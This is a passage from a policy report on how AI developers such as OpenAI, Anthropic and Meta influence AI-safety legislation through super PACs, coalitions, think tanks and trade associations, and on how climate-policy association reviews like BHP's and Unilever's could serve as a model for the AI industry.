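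Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision. According to Stan, some OpenAI staff promised the group a total of more than $200,000 that July. Brockman's message supports the view that staff influenced him, but the May meeting cannot explain the original delay in the second donation, because Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March.

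Brockman's message also shows why a personal donation is hard to separate from the donor's company. He described his first donation as personal, but its effect on OpenAI was at least part of his reason for not making a second. His reasoning is evidence that the donation affected OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company made the donation.

### What Leading the Future supported

On October 21, Rozen reported that Leading the Future was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races while OpenAI's executives asked for federal safety rules. Brockman had recently signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump, promising to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused some industry leaders of "lip service to regulation."

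Leading the Future did not address Brockman's donation in its answer. Hunt said the group wanted members of Congress who would advance "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework." The group has said elsewhere it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." Brockman's personal spokesperson declined to comment. Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI did not mean being against regulation.

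These statements are too general to code, so an analyst has to look at the candidates, not all of whom fit the description of opponents of regulation. Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky, supported federal preemption. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state opposed "heavy-handed" regulation, which doesn't rule out supporting some safety duties. Hashim and Irwin also found $200,000 in spending for Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

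Leading the Future and its affiliates spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, which he lost. Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent a combined $21.3 million on the race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act. That endorsement would score +2 on the scale for positions on bills, but New York had already enacted the law, so the group gave up almost nothing by endorsing it. Its spending against Bores is better evidence of its priorities. The spending was probably also a warning to other legislators, though a group can oppose a candidate for reasons other than one bill.

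The ads contain little about policy. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that Leading the Future's network paid for one ad calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA." Neither ad mentioned AI, and Public First's network also ran ads for both parties that didn't mention it.

### The Delaware companies

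American Mission and Think Big also obscured whom they paid. By late April 2026, 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and about 94% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either.

Its complaint argued that the two companies were shells that concealed which consultants and advertisers did the work. Federal law forbids committees to hide their real vendors this way, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. By October, more than $30 million had passed through the companies, according to Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes.

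Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC could not act on the complaint in October because it lacked a quorum.

The super PACs were paying this money out, so the arrangement does not conceal who donated it. It could still hide evidence linking a super PAC to a developer. If a consultant worked for both OpenAI and Think Big, for example, FEC reports that list Lantern instead of the consultant would not help an analyst discover the overlap.

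### Anthropic's gifts and Meta's super PACs

Anthropic's link to Public First Action is much easier to establish, because the company announced its two gifts, which total $40 million. Public First Action favors AI safety rules, as Anthropic does. It also funds three super PACs. Koltai lists the amounts it gave them:

| Super PAC | Candidates it supports | Received from Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
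| Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans | $7.9 million |
| Public First PAC | Both parties | $1 million |

These transfers total $24.3 million. Anthropic said its gifts could not be used to influence elections, so if Public First Action kept to that condition, it must have raised at least that much from other donors. As a 501(c)(4), it does not have to name its donors, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it complied.

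The condition also has limited practical effect. If Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million of its other donors' money on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that and spend the $10 million on elections instead. Anthropic can truthfully say its own money did not pay for campaign ads, but its gifts may have made more ads possible.

Anthropic and Public First Action may not agree on every measure. Rozen describes the group as opposed to federal preemption, while the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden state frontier AI laws. If Public First Action publicly opposed that draft, there would be a gap between Anthropic and a group it funds, with the group asking for stricter rules. Without such a statement, the group's position on the draft should be left blank.

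Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to the Public First network. An analyst should treat this as a personal donation, like Brockman's to Leading the Future. A company's critics will be tempted to count an executive's donations only when they go to groups the critics dislike.

Meta has several super PACs of its own, including Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to The Nation (2026). The same article lists Leading the Future under OpenAI without separating company money from Brockman's, so analysts should check each group's filings. Totals for business as a whole can't replace this check. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $517 million in corporate spending on the midterms, 12% more than in the whole 2024 election cycle, but this includes industries such as cryptocurrency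 and sports betting.

Meta has taken few known positions on state safety bills in its own name since 2024, so even with complete records of its political spending, there would often be no company position to compare the spending with. By contrast, OpenAI's position on SB 315 is clear, but its responsibility for Leading the Future is disputed.

### The coalition that did not name its sponsor

OpenAI openly supported the policy behind the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, its lobbyists in 2025 opposed a California bill on children's use of chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored and Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed competing ballot measures. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had agreed on a single measure, the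 Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to use age checks and would ban advertising aimed at children.

OpenAI was much less open about the coalition promoting the measure. The San Francisco Standard reported that three OpenAI lawyers had formed it on January 8 and that OpenAI provided all its funding. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, summarizes the Standard's findings:

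- **Website.** Neither the homepage nor the membership page mentioned OpenAI.
- **February emails.** The coalition told child safety groups that the initiative was "sponsored by Common Sense." OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer.
- **March emails.** The coalition asked groups to endorse general principles on child safety, and the fine print naming OpenAI had disappeared.
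- **Members.** Two of the 14 listed organizations resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. Another first heard about it from the Standard.

One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading." Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, refused to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing," or presenting a sponsored campaign as a grassroots one.

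Zukas and Wilkins both rely on the Standard, so their articles do not independently confirm its account. OpenAI did not respond to questions for Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, and no reply from the company to the charge of concealment has been found. In OpenAI's favor, it had announced its support for the ballot measure months before the story appeared and publicly acknowledged supporting the coalition in June. But a group that received an email about general principles in March had little reason to connect it with a ballot measure announced in January.

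The coalition also makes OpenAI's June 1 statement look incomplete. OpenAI wrote that, unlike many technology companies, it had not started an employee-funded political action committee or funded an existing one. But the coalition was a political action committee that OpenAI's lawyers had created and the company had paid for. OpenAI's claim may be literally true, because the coalition was neither employee-funded nor an existing committee, but readers would probably have taken it to mean that OpenAI funded no political action committees.

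Concealing OpenAI's sponsorship made one company's position look like the shared view of many child safety groups. Tobacco companies had used coalitions of their own in much the same way. The gap formula cannot detect this kind of problem because OpenAI and the coalition wanted the same measure, which made the gap zero.

In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI later turned from the ballot to the state legislature. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in its own name to support SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. That letter is far better evidence of OpenAI's position than the coalition's endorsements are.

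### Think tanks and the effect of money

Developers also fund think tanks, which can influence a bill through research and testimony. ITIF's donors include both Anthropic and Meta, which took different positions on SB 1047. If ITIF testified against a safety bill that Anthropic supported and Meta opposed, its donor list would be equally consistent with Meta having bought the testimony and with Anthropic having funded research it disagreed with.

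As with the groups that took tobacco money, a think tank that agrees with its donor may have held the same view before the grant. Even if it did, the grant can make that view more prominent by letting the think tank publish more papers and send more experts to hearings.

To test for a change of view, an analyst could compare the think tank's positions before and after the grant with those of similar organizations that did not receive one:

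Estimated effect = (funded group after − funded group before) − (unfunded groups after − unfunded groups before)

Suppose a think tank's average position on audit bills falls from +1 to −1 after a developer's grant, while the average for similar unfunded groups falls from +1 to 0. The grant's estimated effect is −2 − (−1) = −1. The unfunded groups shifted half as far as the think tank without the money, perhaps because the newer bills were worse. The other half of the think tank's shift might be due to the grant, unless the developer chose the think tank because its views were already moving.

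This test requires the date of the grant, and donor lists often give only the year. It also requires the think tank's positions on several comparable bills before and after that date, which few think tanks will have for frontier AI safety. Internal documents can be more decisive, since a draft report with a donor's edits or a grant agreement that specified the conclusion would show influence without any comparison.

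Andreessen Horowitz is a major backer of both Build American AI and the American Innovators Network, but only Build American AI is linked to Brockman, which allows a rough comparison. According to Transformer, Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, although it had earlier helped run a $10 million campaign for preemption. The American Innovators Network opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

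That pattern suggests the connection to OpenAI mattered, but one pair of groups cannot prove it. Build American AI belonged to a network that was trying to win elections while the public wanted more regulation, so it had an electoral reason to soften its message. It also endorsed SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it.

### A graded test of attribution

An analyst can separate these cases by the link between the developer and the group. The table ranks five kinds of link, from the strongest basis for holding the developer responsible to the weakest.

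| Link | Evidence needed | Example | How to treat the group's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer created the group, chooses its leaders or approves its positions | OpenAI and the child-safety coalition | Treat it as the developer's own |
| Company money | A filing, or an announcement by the developer | Anthropic and Public First Action | Include it in the gap score |
| Shared staff | A named employee's role in the group, with dates | Lehane's advice on creating Leading the Future | Report the link, but leave it out of the score |
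| Executive money | A donation in the executive's name | Brockman and Leading the Future; Amodei and Public First | Attribute it to the executive |
| Investor money | A donation in the investor's name | Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future | Attribute it to the investor |

Control ranks above company money because a company can fund a group that ignores its wishes. The details of a case can make a link stronger than its rank suggests. Shared staff would amount to control if an employee ran the group on the developer's behalf. An executive's donation would count for more if the company planned or reimbursed it, or if the executive owned most of the company.

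OpenAI has all three of the weaker links to Leading the Future. Together they support saying that the company has close ties to the group, but not that OpenAI funds it. Proof that Lehane chose Vlasto for OpenAI, or approved the group's spending, would be a good reason to classify the relationship as control, and Leamer's messages are a reason to look for that proof.

Counting Leading the Future's network as OpenAI's would sometimes make the company look better. On SB 315, OpenAI scores +2 and TechNet −1, a gap of 3 if OpenAI was paying TechNet dues at the time. Build American AI's endorsement of the bill would also score +2. Including it with equal weight would raise the average position of OpenAI's funded groups to 0.5 and cut the gap to 1.5. OpenAI would then appear more consistent because of its ties to a network that spent $8.2 million against the sponsor of New York's safety law. The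 analyst should therefore report election spending separately from positions on bills.

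## How companies have been made to review their associations: the climate record

No law makes an AI developer compare its positions with those of the groups it pays, so outsiders have to do this from filings and letters. In climate policy, investors have persuaded some large companies to make the comparison themselves and publish it. Such a document is called an association review, and it usually has five steps:

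1. The company lists the associations it belongs to that lobby on climate.
2. It compares its own position on each main policy with what each association has said in public.
3. It grades each association, for example as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned.
4. It asks misaligned associations to change their position or stay out of the subject, often with a deadline.
5. If that fails, it disagrees publicly or leaves.

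Some companies compare their trade associations' positions only with company policy, which measures a gap as this report uses the term. Others also compare those positions with what climate scientists say is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

### BHP leaves the World Coal Association

The mining company BHP published an early and unusually detailed review in December 2017. The consulting firm EY compared the public statements of 21 associations with BHP's positions on ten climate and energy policies. According to BHP's *Industry association review* (2017), BHP recorded a difference only where an association had stated a view. It found seven material differences across three associations. According to Clark, in *BHP Billiton Threatens to Leave World Coal Association Over Climate Policy*, BHP immediately decided to stay in the Minerals Council of Australia. It announced its decisions on the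 other two associations in April 2018 (BHP, 2018).

| Association | Differences | Subjects | BHP's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 4 | Emissions targets, the Paris Agreement, carbon pricing, the 2°C goal | Stayed, and took up an invitation to join its energy committee |
| Minerals Council of Australia | 2 | Putting cheap, reliable power ahead of emission cuts; public money for a coal plant | Stayed, and asked the council to stop lobbying where they disagreed |
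| World Coal Association | 1 | Favoring coal over technology-neutral rules | Left |

A company's departure from an association is a poor measure of how large the gap between them was. BHP left the association with the fewest differences and stayed in the one with the most, because its rules also considered the benefits of membership. It would leave only if a difference was likely to affect the policy debate and the association's other work brought too little benefit. If the benefit was large enough, BHP would stay, tell the association's board about the difference, ask it to stop lobbying on that point, and reconsider its membership within 12 months if the lobbying continued. The Chamber's work on free trade counted in its favor. The coal association had little else to offer, since BHP had largely stopped mining coal for power plants, according to Reuters' *BHP says likely to quit global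 coal lobby group* (2017).

The World Coal Association accused BHP of "posturing" and of misrepresenting its policies (Ker, 2017, *BHP misrepresented climate stance, says lobby group the World Coal Association*). The complaint has some basis, because BHP had not consulted any of the associations before publishing, and its main evidence against the World Coal Association was a newspaper interview with that association's chief executive. But BHP called its decision preliminary and gave the association about three months to respond.

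The Minerals Council is better evidence that a review can change an association's position. BHP paid it about A$1.86 million in 2016, roughly 17% of its subscription income, and had a seat on its board. In March 2018, less than three months after the review, the council published a new policy that BHP said dealt with both differences. BHP added that it would work with the council to reflect the new policy in the council's public advocacy, which suggests that the lobbying had not yet changed.

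### Unilever's 2024 review

Unilever, the consumer goods company, published its first review in March 2024, testing 27 associations against both its own positions and climate science. Unilever (2025) reports that 13 took positions at least partly misaligned with one or the other. InfluenceMap's *Iberdrola Disclosure Scorecard* (2025), which uses Unilever as an example of good practice, counts 11 on the scientific test alone, of which one was misaligned (the Tennessee Chamber of Commerce & Industry) and ten were partly aligned.

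Unilever listed an action for each association. It would write to the Tennessee chamber to say that the chamber's positions were not Unilever's, and would encourage the European Round Table for Industry to revise its position on emissions trading. Another 12 associations were "passively aligned," meaning they did little or no climate lobbying, and Unilever planned to push them to do more. According to Planet Tracker's *Unilever’s 2024 Climate Transition Update*, if an association does not change, Unilever may leave, or stay and explain publicly how it will deal with the mismatch.

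Packaging Europe reported that the number of fully aligned associations rose from 13 of 27 to 18 of 26 in the next review, but about half were still only passively aligned. An association that stops lobbying against climate policy can therefore count as aligned without supporting any. That is still an improvement for a company whose dues had paid for the opposition, though a smaller one than it looks from the count.

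### Pressure from investors

Companies rarely began these reviews without outside pressure. In 2017, Australian environmental groups pressed BHP to leave associations that did not share its support for the Paris Agreement, and the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder advocacy group, filed a resolution on the subject. BHP promised a review that September. *Company lobbying and climate change* (Sullivan, Black and colleagues, 2022) notes that several large energy companies later published reviews, often because of investor pressure, and that some then left associations or suspended their membership.

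Investors also set out their expectations in the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying. The Church of England Pensions Board, the Swedish pension fund AP7 and BNP Paribas Asset Management worked on it with the consulting firm Chronos Sustainability. In a policy brief from the same project, Sullivan and colleagues recommend that companies report every year on their own lobbying and that of their associations, and explain any conflict with their public position on climate.

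Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses the highest-emitting companies to cut emissions, gives these expectations some force by including lobbying in its assessments of companies. InfluenceMap supplies the scores, using a method it updated in 2023 to match the Global Standard. It gives a company 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven indicators, for a maximum of 14:

- three for the process: regular monitoring, a published method for judging alignment, and a plan for dealing with misalignment
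- two for the company's own lobbying: finding any misalignment, and acting on it
- two for its associations' lobbying: finding any misalignment, and acting on it

Companies are still publishing reviews. The French power company EDF prepared its *Climate Policy Engagement Review 2025* in early 2026. But most companies have never done one. S&P Global (2025) examined the 2024 disclosures of 12,813 listed companies and found that 11% had a process for checking their lobbying against the Paris Agreement. Only 2%, or about 250 companies, had a clear framework for dealing with associations that disagreed with them. Many of the rest may do little climate lobbying, so these figures may understate how common reviews are among the companies that lobby most on climate. Even among utilities, though, only 30% reported any program to align their lobbying with the agreement.

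### Shell, BP and Total leave US oil associations

Shell announced in April 2019 that it would leave American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), which represents refiners. AFPM had not endorsed the goal of the Paris Agreement and disagreed with Shell about carbon pricing. Planet Tracker's *Climate Transition Mismatch Engagement Sheet* (2024) tells investors to treat the departure as an example of leadership.

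BP followed in February 2020. It left AFPM and the Western States Petroleum Association over carbon pricing, and the Western Energy Alliance over federal regulation of methane. In January 2021, Total, now TotalEnergies, left the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas association. Total objected to API's support for weaker methane rules, its part in a coalition against subsidies for electric cars, its views on carbon pricing, and its backing of candidates who opposed the Paris Agreement.

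A common objection to leaving is that the company loses its influence over the association. BHP gave a version of this argument for staying in the US Chamber. In the earlier weighted-average example, one supportive developer kept its association's position at −0.7, and the position would fall to −1 if that developer left.

However, when a large member leaves, the association loses that member's dues and some of its claim to speak for the industry. Members' complaints also carry more weight if a few members have already left. Departing companies can also organize elsewhere. Mars, Nestlé and Unilever helped form the Sustainable Food Policy Alliance, which Planet Tracker cites as another example of leadership.

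In March 2021, API endorsed a price on carbon, which it had long resisted. Total had left two months earlier, while Shell and BP had stayed and argued for carbon pricing from inside. President Biden had also just taken office, and oil companies might have preferred a carbon price to the regulations he was likely to propose. Any of these three could explain the change, so it does not settle whether leaving or staying is the better way to influence a trade group.

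Leaving a few associations did not end these companies' indirect lobbying. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel lobbying undermines EU climate policy reforms* counts 55 business and trade associations in a network used by seven oil companies, including Shell, BP and TotalEnergies. The seven hold 16 of 45 board seats.

### Whether associations changed

The broadest evidence comes from InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU’s Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025), which covers nearly 200 companies and 80 associations.

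| Share of organizations | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at least partly aligned with climate science | 24% | 52% |
| Companies fully aligned | 3% | 23% |
| Companies misaligned | 34% | 13% |
| Associations aligned | 2% | 12% |

InfluenceMap's press release, *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025), gives the first figure as 27% rather than 24%, a difference that hardly matters. A news report reposted by e-mc2.gr, *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*, describes the associations' 12% as those "aligned or partly aligned." This inconsistency does matter, because it would put the associations 40 points behind companies.

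The report's own grades rule this out. Of the 25 leading associations whose grades it lists, 18 are at D+ or above, which InfluenceMap treats as at least partial alignment in its Iberdrola scorecard. Those 18 alone would be more than a fifth of the 80 associations, so the 12% must cover full alignment only. The fair comparison is therefore with the companies' rise from 3% to 23%. Associations have changed about half as much as companies, so the lag is real but much smaller.

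The 12% figure also understates how much associations improved. Of the 23 graded in both years, 19 got higher grades, two stayed the same and two got lower grades. BusinessEurope, the main cross-industry group, rose only from E+ to D−.

InfluenceMap suspects a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which associations represent the few members that lobby hardest against climate policy. According to the news report, companies may also be sending unpopular requests through their associations. These are the compromise and shelter explanations described earlier, and the figures fit both.

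None of this shows that reviews caused the improvement. The EU proposed and passed most of its Green Deal in the same years, which changed what companies and associations had to respond to. A better test would compare associations whose largest members published reviews with similar ones whose members did not, but no such study has turned up.

Associations may also have learned to make their opposition sound friendlier. In February 2024, the European Chemical Industry Council coordinated the Antwerp Declaration, which backed the EU's climate targets but urged lawmakers to avoid prescriptive rules for meeting them. The council's grade rose from D to C− between 2019 and 2025. LobbyMap weights specific policies most heavily, so friendlier wording alone should not raise a grade by much, but it may have more effect when a company grades its own associations.

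### When companies grade their own associations

Iberdrola, a Spanish power company, has a careful process for reviewing its associations, but it still misses most of the problems. InfluenceMap scores the company's own lobbying at 79 out of 100 and praises its plan for dealing with misaligned associations. Under the plan, Iberdrola first raises the issue, then sends a "notification of dissatisfaction," then warns that it is considering leaving. If the association has no credible plan to change within 12 months, Iberdrola will suspend or end its membership, ask the association to stay out of the subject, or disagree publicly.

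The plan depends on finding the misalignment first. In 2024, Iberdrola assessed 64 associations and put 57 of them in its top two classes, "Leadership" and "Aligned." Its US subsidiary, Avangrid, assessed five more and found one misaligned. InfluenceMap, using its own database, found two misaligned associations and seven partly misaligned ones. Iberdrola and Avangrid had missed seven of those nine. The review also left out the Confederation of British Industry, to which Iberdrola's subsidiary ScottishPower belongs. Iberdrola scored 6 out of 14 on the scorecard in both 2023 and 2024, and we found no response to it from the company.

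Part of the disagreement comes from how Iberdrola scores associations. It averages their scores on five broad criteria, such as support for net zero emissions and for clean technologies. An association can score well on these while opposing a particular law. CCIA would benefit in the same way from an AI review that gave it credit for supporting "thoughtful and workable" rules.

Companies judge their own lobbying even more generously. As of August 2025, according to InfluenceMap, no company had reported any conflict between its own lobbying and the 1.5°C goal. InfluenceMap agreed with Danone, which checked 12 of its positions, that it had no conflicts to report, but disagreed with the same conclusion from Sasol, a South African energy company that checked five.

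Bringing in outsiders, the usual remedy for companies grading themselves, helps less than it seems to. BHP drew its own conclusions from EY's analysis. Unilever hired the consulting firm Volans, which relied heavily on InfluenceMap's LobbyMap data. InfluenceMap then gave Unilever top marks for identifying the same misalignments as LobbyMap. Those marks are good evidence that Unilever did not hide anything InfluenceMap knew about, but they do not independently verify LobbyMap's judgments.

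Even a flawed review is useful to outsiders, because it commits the company to a dated list of memberships and a stated view of each association. InfluenceMap could show what Iberdrola had missed only because Iberdrola had published its assessments.

### What shareholders have asked of AI developers

We found no shareholder proposal asking a developer to review its associations' positions on AI safety. The table shows the most similar requests at four listed companies.

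| Company | Year | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | Align lobbying with its child safety commitments | 5.3% support |
| Alphabet | 2026 | Give the board's audit committee oversight of AI, including public policy risks | 3.7% support |
| Amazon | 2026 | A proposal on responsible AI | Left off the ballot |
| Meta | Before 2025 | Disclose payments for direct and indirect lobbying | 20.6% support |
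| Microsoft | 2025 | None on lobbying among six shareholder proposals | – |

The 2025 Alphabet proposal came closest to an association review, because it asked whether the company's lobbying matched its public commitments. The board opposed it. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, also opposed it in *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025). TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* reported 655 million votes for the proposal and 11.8 billion against.

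The raw percentage understates support among outside investors. Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each, which gave them 52.9% of the voting power in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If they held a similar share in 2025 and voted against the proposal, support among everyone else was around 13%. That is still low, but the proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it. Meta's outside shareholders have the same problem, because its founder controls 60.8% of the votes.

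The 2026 Alphabet proposal mostly concerned human rights and board oversight. Its text, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, mentions "public policy and regulatory risks pertaining to AI" but includes no request for information on which side the company or its associations took.

Meta's vote on lobbying payments drew much more support, according to PRI's *Lobbying Expenditures Disclosure at FACEBOOK, INC*. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* lists ten shareholder proposals at Meta in 2026, none of them about lobbying. Microsoft's next shareholder meeting is on December 8, 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting* page.

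Investors seem more willing to support disclosure of political spending than proposals about AI. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) found that political spending proposals at US companies averaged 31.6% support in the first half of the year, more than any other environmental or social topic. Five had won majorities in 2025. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6% in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024, according to Glass Lewis. Shareholders who want AI companies to review their trade associations might therefore win more support by presenting the review as a request for political disclosure.

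Investors may also struggle to get such a proposal on the ballot. In November 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to exclude proposals. Amazon kept seven of 13 proposals off its ballot in 2026, including the one on responsible AI. In 2025, it tried to exclude 12, but SEC staff agreed on only five. Investors are also filing fewer proposals. Proxy Preview (2026) counted 184 environmental, social and governance resolutions, 47% fewer than in 2025, although lobbying and political spending was still the most common subject, with 45.

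OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the clearest positions on state bills, have not yet held a public shareholder meeting, so this route has not been open there. Their private investors and staff could also ask for a review. OpenAI employees have pressed the company to explain its ties to Leading the Future.

### What an AI association review should contain

An AI review could borrow most of the climate model, without the 1.5°C benchmark. The table suggests the minimum contents.

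| Item | What the developer should publish | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Memberships | Every association, coalition, think tank and advocacy group it pays, including through subsidiaries, with start and end dates | Iberdrola's review left out a subsidiary's association |
| Money and role | The amount paid, the share spent on lobbying, and any board or committee seats | Shows how much say the developer could have had |
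| Measures | All major safety and preemption bills of the year, chosen by a published rule | Prevents the developer from picking only bills on which everyone agreed |
| Its own position | A position on each bill, or a statement that it took none | Exposes silence |
| The association's position | The position on each version of the bill, with a link to the letter or testimony | General support for regulation should not count |
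| Requests | What the developer asked the association to do, and when | Public records almost never show this |
| Action | Any public disagreement, deadline or departure, and what the association did next | Lets readers check last year's promises |
| Outside check | Who checked the review, and what evidence they saw | Limits self-grading |

A developer's own positions matter more in a review of AI trade groups than a company's did in the climate reviews. BHP had already published positions on all ten policies its review covered. Google has no known position on Illinois SB 315, so a review that compared only stated positions would find no difference between Google and CCIA on the bill. Google should have to say whether it supported the bill, opposed it or chose not to take a position.

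The deadlines also need to be much shorter. BHP and Iberdrola gave associations up to 12 months to change, which suits a long dispute over carbon pricing. In Illinois, only 16 days passed between TechNet's objection to the audits at a hearing and CCIA's request for a veto. A developer that disagrees with its association on a bill moving that quickly should tell legislators before they vote and explain the disagreement in its next annual review.

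An association may object that members' requests are confidential and that publishing them would discourage frank debate. A developer could avoid most of this problem by reporting only its own requests. For SB 315, OpenAI could say when it paid dues to TechNet and whether it asked TechNet to support the audits, without revealing what any other member wanted.
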